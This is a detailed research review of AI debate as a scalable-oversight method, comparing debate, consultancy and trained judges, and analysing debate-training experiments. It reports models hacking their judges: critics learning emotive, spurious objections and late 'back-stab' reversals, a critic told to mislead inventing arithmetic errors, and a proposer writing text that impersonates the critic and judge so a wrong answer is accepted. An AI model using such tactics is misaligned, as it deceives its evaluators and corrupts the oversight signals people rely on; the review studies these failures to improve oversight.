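Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. For the three pairs that gained, verdicts were the same with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. This critic reasons before deciding whether to agree, whereas Arcadia's critic has to start accusing straight away, a difference that matters for false starts. The judge gained even though it could read this reasoning, including the abandoned ideas. But the experiment did not compare critiques with and without abandoned objections, so the judge might have gained more if they had been removed.

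### What debate is being compared with

The June update added three sets of competition mathematics problems and gave separate macro-F1 scores for each amount of text the judge could read.

| Subject | Debater / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence (consultancy) | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
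| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
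| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains over consultancy, including the gpt-oss pair on maths. The gpt-oss gain disappears when debate is compared with the bare answer instead (0.746 against 0.750). On maths, the proposer's defence lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points in all three pairs, so debate there was partly undoing that damage. The simplest way to avoid the damage is to leave out the defence. Adding one critique to the bare answer clearly raised the judge's score in four rows and changed it by less than 3 points in the other four.

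A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges that say "correct" and "wrong" about equally often. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so they could score lower without being less informed. The researchers replied by calculating the score for random guessing at each format's acceptance rate. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, these scores differed by about 1 point, while the measured gap between the formats was 14 points.

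Plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points for both logic pairs, 7.6 for the stronger Qwen pair on code, 5.0 for gpt-oss on maths and 2.5 for the stronger Qwen pair on maths. These gains are smaller because most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge that accepts answers too readily loses little accuracy.

Training depends on the gap between the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Youden's J measures this gap and is 0 for any judge that guesses, however often it says yes. The researchers report that debate raised J significantly in all five rows they count as gains, and their balanced accuracy figures imply increases in J of about 12 to 29 points over consultancy. This is good evidence of a real effect, though the objection about the bare answer still applies to the maths results.

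### When both answers are wrong

Earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of the same group had reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in 4 and did better in 1. Half of the conditions had two proposers. Each wrote a solution and defended it against the other, and the judge could accept both, one or neither.

Debate did worst on programming problems where both proposers were wrong. With GPT-5-mini debaters and a GPT-5-nano judge, the verdicts were right 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that two debaters who answer each other's objections look like two sides of a real disagreement, so the judge concludes that at least one of them must be right.

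Over all the programming problems, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Youden's J, the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones, therefore couldn't exceed 0.10 after debate, compared with 0.70 without speeches. Overall accuracy hides much of this difference because both proposers were right on 82% of the problems. In a training run, though, the proposers would soon learn that the judge accepts nearly anything.

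Some of the solutions labelled wrong may have been correct, since 171 of the 1,140 problems in the original collection had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous descriptions. Elasky and Nakasako repaired the collection before running these experiments but later dropped it because of its answer quality. They also abandoned debates with two proposers after realising that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each one only on its own answer.

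Debate showed some promise on the harder task, ARC-AGI with a single proposer. Without selection, the judge was right 72.6% of the time under debate and 78.0% under consultancy. Selecting the best of four speeches raised accuracy under debate to 80.1% and lowered it under consultancy to 75.0%. This was debate's only win among the 16 conditions. Selecting speeches did not change the solutions, so the result can't show whether training would produce better answers.

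These results are more consistent with the later ones than they look. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B were the judges in February, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from a critic in the later experiments either. Both studies suggest that the judge is the limiting factor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that, in debates about TruthfulQA questions, the judge's success rose with its general ability, while the debaters' success did not change with theirs. The debaters' result is expected because two equally strong debaters cancel each other out, and it doesn't mean that a judge can be arbitrarily weak.

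### Judges who already have a view

The judges in the 2023 experiment started with no strong opinion about the passage, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists as a limitation. In practice, a supervisor may be confidently wrong before the debate begins.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups, and mainstream judges benefited more. Consultancy made people more confident even when they stayed wrong. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

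*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, controls for prior belief more strictly. A judge that is right after a debate may have already known the answer, so the researchers asked for answers before and after the debate. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each topic has a true general view and a false one that makes the wrong answers more likely. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than limiting an existing market. About half of the judges in each condition started with the false view.

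Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five conditions, 507 people took part. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition but barely changed under consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise in correct answers from 41% to 57.6% is encouraging, but slightly less so than it first appears. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If the debate only made people doubt their first answer and guess again, accuracy would still rise to 50%. Only the part above 50% shows that people learned which side was right, and with 92 people the uncertainty around 57.6% is about 10 points either way. The consultancy group also started at chance, so it had less to correct. After the debate, the researchers asked a different question on the same topic to see whether the correction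 had spread, and 58.4% answered correctly, which is close to the main result but not significantly above chance.

Human judges in the pooled debate conditions were right 61.3% of the time, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. A developer could therefore keep only the confident verdicts, though this would discard many verdicts.

AI judges needed a different control because most of the facts were probably in their training data. The researchers ran them once with no instructions about belief and once with a system prompt assigning them the true or the false general view.

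| Judge | No assigned view: before → after debate (%) | Assigned view: before → after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Judges without an assigned view were so accurate before the debate that it had little room to help, and it significantly improved only GPT-5.2. All three small open models became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

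Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the view it was assigned as a judge, which average accuracy doesn't show. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that view was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect in both cases. A judge like this would reward a proposer mostly according to its prior belief, whatever the critic finds.

### Adding more judges

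If judges make independent mistakes, the majority verdict of several should be right more often than the verdict of one. The same experiment tested panels of people and panels of three or seven AI models.

Human judges were most accurate after the debate when the researchers combined their answers using confidence-weighted voting. The accuracy of these group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers calculated both sets of figures from answers they had already collected. People who discussed the debate with each other after reading it did not become more accurate (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after).

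Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Under this rule, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, so the larger side usually won. When the panel did not have to agree, a correct minority gave in more often than a wrong one, even though judges in the correct minority reported slightly more confidence.

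Adding more copies of one model can't average out its errors, because the copies share them. Panels of seven that mixed several models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models got slightly worse. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas in their prompts, so it isn't clear that using different models caused the improvement. The researchers did not try voting with mixed panels, which would be the natural next test given how well voting worked for people.

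### Judges who respond to style

Adding judges might not solve the problem of rhetorical tactics, because when Liu and colleagues tested four of them, the opponent's replies did not cancel the tactics' effect on verdicts. The effect was statistically significant only for the four tactics taken together.

The effect may be larger than in an ordinary debate, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. This selection is arguably realistic for training, since reinforcement learning also favors whatever sways the judge. But only one side used the tactics in each debate. In training, both sides would learn them, and nobody knows whether the tactics would then cancel out or just make the debate harder to follow.

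*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the weaknesses of debates without a fixed form.

### A judge trained on the game

So far, the judges have been language models or people, none of them trained to judge debates. A judge that has learned how the debaters choose their arguments could take this into account. Testing this takes a lot of compute with language models but much less with images, where the judge can be a small neural network.

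In the image experiments that compare debate with consultancy, the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and must classify the image. An agent that sees the whole image commits to a class and picks cells to support its choice. In debate, an adversary picks half of the cells. The agents calculate their best moves against the current judge, so they need no training. The important measure is how often the agent commits to the true class.

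The researchers first used a frozen judge that had learned only from randomly chosen cells. With this judge, as mentioned earlier, consultancy got worse as the agent became more capable and debate did not. At full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six versions of the image datasets, by 5 to 23 points. Someone who tested only this judge would probably report a success for debate.

When they then updated the judge after every game on what the agents had just shown it, debate's advantage over consultancy mostly vanished. On handwritten digits, with a judge that could see the agent's claimed class, consultancy produced the true class 94.4% of the time and the best debate 94.1%. On a hard version of a clothing dataset, one form of debate led by 76.2% to 75.5%. The trained judge had learned to believe the agent's claim unless the cells contradicted it, which was enough to keep the agent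 honest. Knowing who had revealed each cell made almost no difference to this judge. For trained judges that could not see the claim, it added 5 to 12 points on handwritten digits, at least under the rule where the adversary only attacks.

One version also reproduced the problem Elasky and Nakasako had with two proposers. When the adversary could commit to the same class as the agent, it often did, and then neither side had a reason to reveal informative cells. The accuracy of a judge that saw only the cells dropped to about 58%, roughly what it would get from random cells.

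These image results don't show that debate is useless with good judges. Four cells of a picture leave no room for argument, and the true class usually looks most likely from random cells anyway, which won't be true of a subtle bug. But the language models that judged code, puzzles and factual claims are closer to the frozen judge, so the opponent's regularising effect may explain part of their gain from debate.

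### Evidence, computation and doubt

The findings conflict less if a debate can affect a judge in several ways and each experiment measured a different mixture of them.

Debate gives some judges evidence they lacked. Judges who could not see the passage got quotations from it, and the people in the October 2026 study got facts about technologies they had barely heard of. The AI judges in that study already knew most of those facts. This difference in knowledge would explain why people gained and models mostly did not, even if people are not better judges. The explanation also fits the finding from earlier work on hidden passages that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

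On code and logic puzzles, the judge already has all the evidence but lacks computation. A critic that finds a failing input has done a search the judge could not do, and the judge only has to confirm the result, which is usually easier. The gain depends on whether the critic searches better than the judge and whether the judge does confirm the result, which are the two conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Giving the judge more tokens to reason with should help it confirm results but would also shrink the critic's advantage.

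Of these effects, doubt is the easiest for researchers to mistake for another. A judge that can't evaluate the arguments may find both sides equally convincing. If it has to pick one of two answers, it guesses, and its accuracy moves towards 50%. This raises accuracy for people who began at 41% and lowers it for Gemma-3-4B, which began at 72%. If a judge can accept both answers, it may do so, as GPT-5-nano seems to have done when it approved 90% of the wrong programs.

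Experiments could separate these effects by giving one judge the same questions with and without the source text, and by pairing that judge with critics of different strengths. Elasky and colleagues planned a related test after a reader pointed out that their judges and critics always came from the same model family and may share blind spots. If they do, a critic from another family should help more than an equally accurate one from the judge's own family, because its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the judge's.

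Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned false view doesn't fit these patterns. It moved further from the truth after the debate instead of learning from it or drifting towards a guess. The prompt may be responsible, since it told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. If the model resolved this conflict by staying in character, it was following instructions and would be a poor stand-in for a person who sincerely holds a mistaken belief.

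## Debate training with short reasoning: critics learn to exaggerate

Few of the experiments on judges trained the debaters to win. Wells and colleagues did so in 2026, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. During training, the proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

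### Six steps of at most 768 tokens

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both debaters. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the Qwen model in others. Training changed only the debaters.

Wells and colleagues chose a proposer and a critic because two rival proposers, each free to choose an answer, often presented essentially the same solution and then either conceded or argued over minor details. A critic whose only job is to attack guarantees a disagreement, but it will also attack correct solutions.

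The longer protocol has six steps.

| Step | Writer | Text | Hidden from the opponent and the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | Private reasoning | Yes |
| 2 | Proposer | Solution | No |
| 3 | Critic | Private reasoning | Yes |
| 4 | Critic | Critique | No |
| 5 | Proposer | Rebuttal | No |
| 6 | Critic | Final response | No |

Each step was limited to 768 tokens, so a debater had little room to solve the problem or find a flaw before committing to a public position. There was no private step before the rebuttal or the final response, so the critic had to write its closing argument in a single pass. The shorter protocol ended after the first critique.

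The game was zero-sum, so the critic lost whatever the proposer gained from the verdict. The judge chose among three verdicts, and Wells and colleagues were unsure whether those options suited the task.

Wells and colleagues compared both protocols with two ways of training a proposer alone. In consultancy, the reward depended on the judge's verdict on the unopposed proposer, and in the other method it depended on a check against the known answer. They expected consultancy to do worst, because a weak judge gives noisy rewards that a proposer can exploit, and training on known answers to do best. A good debate protocol should come close to training on known answers.

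### Better answers and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate protocols finished between consultancy and training on the known answers, as expected.

With the Qwen model as judge, the four curves did not separate. This judge could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had almost nothing to add. The result also fits the condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone. A critic that starts as the same model as the judge is unlikely to meet that condition.

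With the weak judge and the longer protocol, judge accuracy instead fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by contrast, judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about a passage, so both sides had the same kind of task. In Wells and colleagues' game, the critic can win only if the judge rejects the solution, and it gets no reward for recognising a correct one.

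Judge accuracy can fall partly because the proposer improves. Suppose a judge always accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions are correct, its verdicts are right 60% of the time. If 80% are correct, its verdicts are right only 50% of the time, because the judge does worse on correct solutions and now sees more of them. Wells and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by also measuring how often the judge rejected correct solutions, and that rate rose.

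### Harsh objections and late reversals

Wells and colleagues read transcripts to find out how the critic was winning, and found two strategies.

One strategy was to make harsh, spurious objections. Whatever the solution, the critic would repeat in emotive terms that it was inadequate, without identifying a specific mistake. It might say that the solution was incomplete, then that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", and then that it was not sufficient as a proof. The weak judge seemed unable to resist the tone.

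Some of these complaints may have been partly true. MATH grading checks only the final result, and a solution can reach the right result while skipping steps, especially if it has to fit into 768 tokens. A judge that required a complete proof could reasonably reject such a solution. That standard would differ from the one used to measure proposer accuracy, and clearer instructions to the judge might remove some of the disagreement.

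The other strategy, which Wells and colleagues call a back-stab, appeared only in the longer protocol. The critic agreed in its first critique that the solution seemed correct, then declared it incorrect in its final response. This works partly because of the order of the turns. The proposer gets only one rebuttal, at a point when the critic has raised no objection, and can't reply to the final response.

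Wells and colleagues attribute both strategies mainly to two features of the game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, with no offsetting reward for honesty, and it always speaks last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had debaters write their arguments at the same time, because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour a speaker who has seen the opponent's argument.

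Kenton and colleagues describe a related advantage for the critic. The critic sees a finished solution and can adapt its attack to it, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack the critic picks. The critic would keep this advantage even if the proposer had the last word.

### Why the proposer can still learn

The earlier example with 100 problems showed that a proposer can still gain by being right while its judge gets worse. What the proposer learns from this depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update the model.

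For each problem, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates, each with its own solution. They calculated each proposer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the eight proposers from that proposer's reward. They calculated the critics' advantages the same way, using the average reward of the eight critics. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

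In an invented example, a proposer offers eight solutions, six correct and two wrong. The proposer earns 1 for each accepted solution and 0 for each rejected one.

| | Early in training | After the critic learns to exaggerate | Judge rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Judge accuracy | 88% | 50% | 25% |
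| Average reward | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total advantage of the correct solutions | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Total advantage of the wrong solutions | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |

In the middle column, the judge does no better than chance, but both solutions it accepts are correct. Each has an advantage of 0.75, and the other six have −0.25. Four of those six are also correct, so training pushes the model slightly away from some correct solutions. The push towards the two accepted solutions is larger, and overall the model still moves towards correct answers.

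The general rule is short. If a group of n attempts contains c correct and w wrong ones, and the judge accepts a share a of the correct and b of the wrong, the correct attempts have a total advantage of

(c × w / n) × (a − b)

The last factor, a − b, is Youden's J, so the proposer has a usable signal as long as J is above 0. Wells and colleagues similarly conclude from their curves that even a proposer that expects rejection does best by giving its best solution.

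Theoretical work on debate usually studies which answers a judge could certify by reading a debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning instead. The example shows that verdicts that would be worthless as certificates can still teach the proposer something.

### What the critic learns from the same rewards

The rule works less well for the critic. In the middle column, the critic wins six of the eight debates, and each winning critique has an advantage of 0.25. Four of those six critiques attack correct solutions, so training mostly reinforces spurious objections. Early in training, the critic wins only once, by attacking a wrong solution, and the algorithm strongly reinforces that critique.

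This gets worse as the proposer improves, because the critic has fewer real flaws to find. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it has found a real flaw can win at most 10% of its debates. To win more often, it has to persuade the judge that a correct solution is flawed.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues generated several critiques of each solution to train the critic. Comparing critiques of the same solution removes the advantage a critique gets when the solution it attacks happens to be wrong. But when the solution is correct, the critic can still win only with a spurious critique.

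### How far the judge can deteriorate

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the proposer's progress depends on the critic's honesty. They weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. They then told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts were worse than with the normal critic, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much. They had also told the proposer to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore that instruction.

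In preliminary runs without a limit on critique length, however, the critic won on almost all problems and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The last column of the table explains only part of this. A judge that rejects everything gives no signal, so the proposer should stop improving rather than get worse. One possible reason for the collapse is that a single model played both roles, and Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning.

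The argument also assumes that the proposer has to answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts to train models that could decline to answer. At its default threshold, the judge rewarded enough wrong answers that the models learned 7 to 19 of them per 100 training questions, but they withheld almost nothing they knew. A stricter threshold cut this to about one wrong answer per 100, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions.

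A proposer that could say "I don't know" might react to an exaggerating critic in the same way. Within the group of eight, training would treat a solution and a refusal equally if both earned 0. If a refusal were penalized less than a rejected solution, training would favour refusals even on problems the model can solve. Wells and colleagues required their proposer to write a solution to each problem, so they did not test this.

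### Whether the critic's dishonesty matters

Both groups measure success mainly by the proposer's answers. Kenton and colleagues go further. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they say debate can work correctly even when the critic lies. Wells and colleagues say such a protocol may be acceptable if only the quality of the solutions matters, but they also regard the critic's judge hacking as possibly their most important observation.

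In their case for debate, Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for small acts of misconduct during training, such as changing the tests it is supposed to pass, may come to behave badly in general. Debate training could cause the same problem if one model plays both roles, because the model is rewarded for fabricating flaws as the critic while it learns to solve problems as the proposer. Measuring the proposer's accuracy on mathematics would not show whether the critic's habits had spread to other situations.

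Exaggeration would probably do more harm on less precise tasks. Even a weak judge may be able to check a step in a calculation, but almost anyone could call a policy report incomplete, often with some justification. The gap between the acceptance rates of good and bad reports could then shrink much sooner than it does in mathematics.

### An accusation withdrawn and an agreement withdrawn

Arcadia Alignment's critic often withdrew its accusations. In the back-stab, the critics that Wells and colleagues trained withdrew an agreement instead, and in their harsh critiques they retracted nothing.

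Unlike Arcadia's critic, these critics had a little private space to reason and had learned from thousands of verdicts which wording wins. Either difference may explain why they did not withdraw their accusations.

When a critic endorsed a solution and then condemned it, the weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, sided with the condemnation more and more often. This doesn't support the idea that false objections make judges suspicious, though a careful reader might stop trusting a critic that contradicts itself. The judge may have treated the reversal as an honest change of mind, or given most weight to whatever came last.

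Arcadia's conjecture is still an unmeasured observation, because Wells and colleagues also did not compare valid objections with and without earlier false ones.

### Google DeepMind's reply about the cap

Kenton and colleagues think the 768-token limit made the experiment less realistic. They say the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training started, both as a solver and as a judge of solutions, and therefore also as a critic. They think this is why Wells and colleagues "artificially" weakened the debaters with a short chain of thought. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems, and the model still had room to improve as a solver and critic without such a limit.

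Wells and colleagues agree with part of the diagnosis. They had already excluded the easier problems, and they reported difficulty finding datasets on which debate training could still improve a large open model, because developers had already optimised their models for many such datasets. The Qwen judge's near-perfect performance at the start of training also suggests this.

But the cap also made the training affordable. Each training step involved 512 debates of up to about 4,600 tokens each and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. With a cap ten times as high, a run would have cost roughly $2,500 or more if the model used the full allowance. It is therefore unclear whether saturation or cost was the main reason for the limit, and Kenton and colleagues present their explanation as a guess.

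Because of the cap, a model that can solve a problem in 2,000 tokens but not in 768 can raise its score by learning to be brief. That would raise accuracy in all four runs, including the one trained on the known answers, without making the model better at mathematics. Re-testing the trained proposers without a cap would show how much of the improvement remains.

The cap explains the critic's exaggeration less well, because critics also learn to exaggerate without one. Kenton and colleagues put no limit on hidden reasoning, and their critics still learned to write in bold and capitals and to announce catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The two groups disagree about how realistic the cap is, but they agree about what critics learn without restrictions. A cap does give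 critics more reason to bluff, since they have little time to search for a flaw and an emotive accusation takes few tokens. To find out how much it adds, researchers would have to train the same debaters with the same judge under a short and a long limit, which neither group did.

### Untested parts and proposed repairs

Wells and colleagues call their results "signs of life". The main curves come from one random seed and one dataset. The researchers ran other experiments that were consistent with these results, but had not analysed them on a larger scale. Three repeats of all four protocols would have cost about $3,000.

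They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and were to some extent looking for a positive result. This weakens the evidence that debate beat consultancy. It matters less for the rising rejection of correct solutions, which they saw within a single run of debate and with both judges.

The critic learned to exaggerate even though the prompts encouraged the debaters to seek the truth. Wells and colleagues did not test prompts without this encouragement. They also did not try a frozen critic, so they can't say whether training the critic helped the proposer. Arcadia's best-of-N results raise the same doubt.

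They suggest two changes to the game. The first is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. This only works if someone can recognise a successful defence. If the same weak judge has to decide, a critic that can persuade it that a correct solution is wrong may also persuade it that a sound defence has failed.

The second is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic could not tailor its closing attack to the rebuttal. But a critic that agreed at first could still save its accusation for the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer it. A rule against new objections in final statements would prevent this if the judge enforced it.

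Wells and colleagues don't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether each would only expose a subtler strategy. Changing the judge's instructions and available verdicts may also help. Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic more directly by limiting how many words the judge would see.

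## Debate training with hidden reasoning and a word limit on critiques

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer and the critic reason in private for as long as they liked, and limited only the length of the critiques and rebuttals that the judge would read.

The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had completed supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). It played both roles and trained on both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers trained on a random half of the questions and tested on the rest.

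The study compared debate with two other ways of training. In the judge-only baseline, the same judge read the proposer's solution without a critic. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the known correct answer. This gives a rough upper limit on what a better judge could achieve.

Before any deduction for length, the proposer received a reward of r, the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. These rewards always add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing what either side should do. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

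For each question, the training program picked one turn at random to improve. If it picked the solution, the model wrote several solutions and a single critique of each. If it picked the critique, the model wrote one solution and several critiques of it. Each solution's reward therefore depended on a single critique, which made the reward noisy. Arcadia avoided this by averaging over 50 critiques. Taking eight votes from the judge reduces the noise from its inconsistency, but not the noise from which critique it happens to read.

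### Scoring a judge that can fail in two directions

A proposer hacks the judge by getting wrong answers accepted, and a critic by getting correct ones rejected. Kenton and colleagues wanted a measure that would show either failure, so they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the correct answers the judge accepts, and TN the wrong answers it rejects. FP counts the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. In the invented example below, the proposer gives 65 correct and 35 wrong answers each time, and only the judge's behaviour changes.

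| | Working judge | Judge hacked by the proposer | Judge hacked by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 55 | 62 | 10 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 3 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 10 | 28 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 25 | 7 | 34 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The reward rises in one case and drops sharply in the other, but the coefficient falls in both. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. The definition is imperfect because the coefficient also depends on how many answers are correct. If the working judge kept the same acceptance rates while the proposer improved from 65 to 75 correct answers, the coefficient would fall from 0.56 to 0.53. That change is small, so a large fall still points to a worse judge.

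### Two points of accuracy and a judge that lasts

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Checked against known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 points over the baseline, and the ceiling is 4.7 points above it, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

That percentage is imprecise. The lower bounds that Kenton and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.5 points for debate's advantage, or between a sixth and three quarters of the gap. They warn that their calculation is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one question as independent, when attempts at a hard question tend to fail together. If this correlation cut the effective number of attempts to a third, the interval would include zero.

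The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's coefficient fell steadily and accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. Under debate, the coefficient remained stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Comparing only the peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because finding the peak requires the correct answers. A developer training a model to write research reports doesn't have those answers and would not know when to stop training.

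Debate was slower to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

They also checked whether the players had finished learning. The win rate alone isn't enough to tell, because it can hold steady when neither side is improving or when both are improving at the same pace. In the run with a 100-word limit, they had proposers debate critics from slightly different points in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear cycling, in which each side keeps relearning how to beat the other's latest habits.

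### How the lone proposer fooled the judge

One published example from the baseline shows what a critic could have prevented. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

The proposer reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could be left on the pile, with letter 9 on top, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 1 places for letter 9 in the order, plus one case in which it has already been typed. Adding k + 2 over all the subsets gives 704.

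After its calculation, the proposer wrote a long passage in which "Bob", the critic, approves each step and the judge finds the argument easy to follow. This protocol had no critic. The judge then repeated the proposer's steps and accepted the answer 128. Text like this, impersonating the judge or the critic, appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checks became more superficial.

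Tricks like this spread easily to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new questions than on those it had practised, while the model trained against the judge showed a smaller gap in its reward. A model that learns to exploit an error the judge makes on every question can use it on new ones, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. This supports Arcadia's worry about "universal judge-hacking" and suggests that even a few hackable questions in a large training set could do disproportionate damage.

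A critic could have refuted the answer of 128 by writing "letter 9 may arrive after some of the others have been typed". Under debate, the late-stage proposer didn't impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### What the word limit prevents

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer text. If longer critiques win more votes regardless of their content, training will make critiques longer.

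A penalty discourages long critiques. Suppose the limit is 100 words and each extra word reduces the reward by 0.01. A 140-word critique loses 0.40, so the extra length increases the total reward only if it wins at least four more of the eight votes. The researchers don't report their actual penalty rate.

The researchers ran debate training once at each of three critique limits (50, 100 and 150 words) and once more with a different prompt for the critic. All four runs had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, so they pooled the results and published no separate curves. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and could occasionally dominate the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

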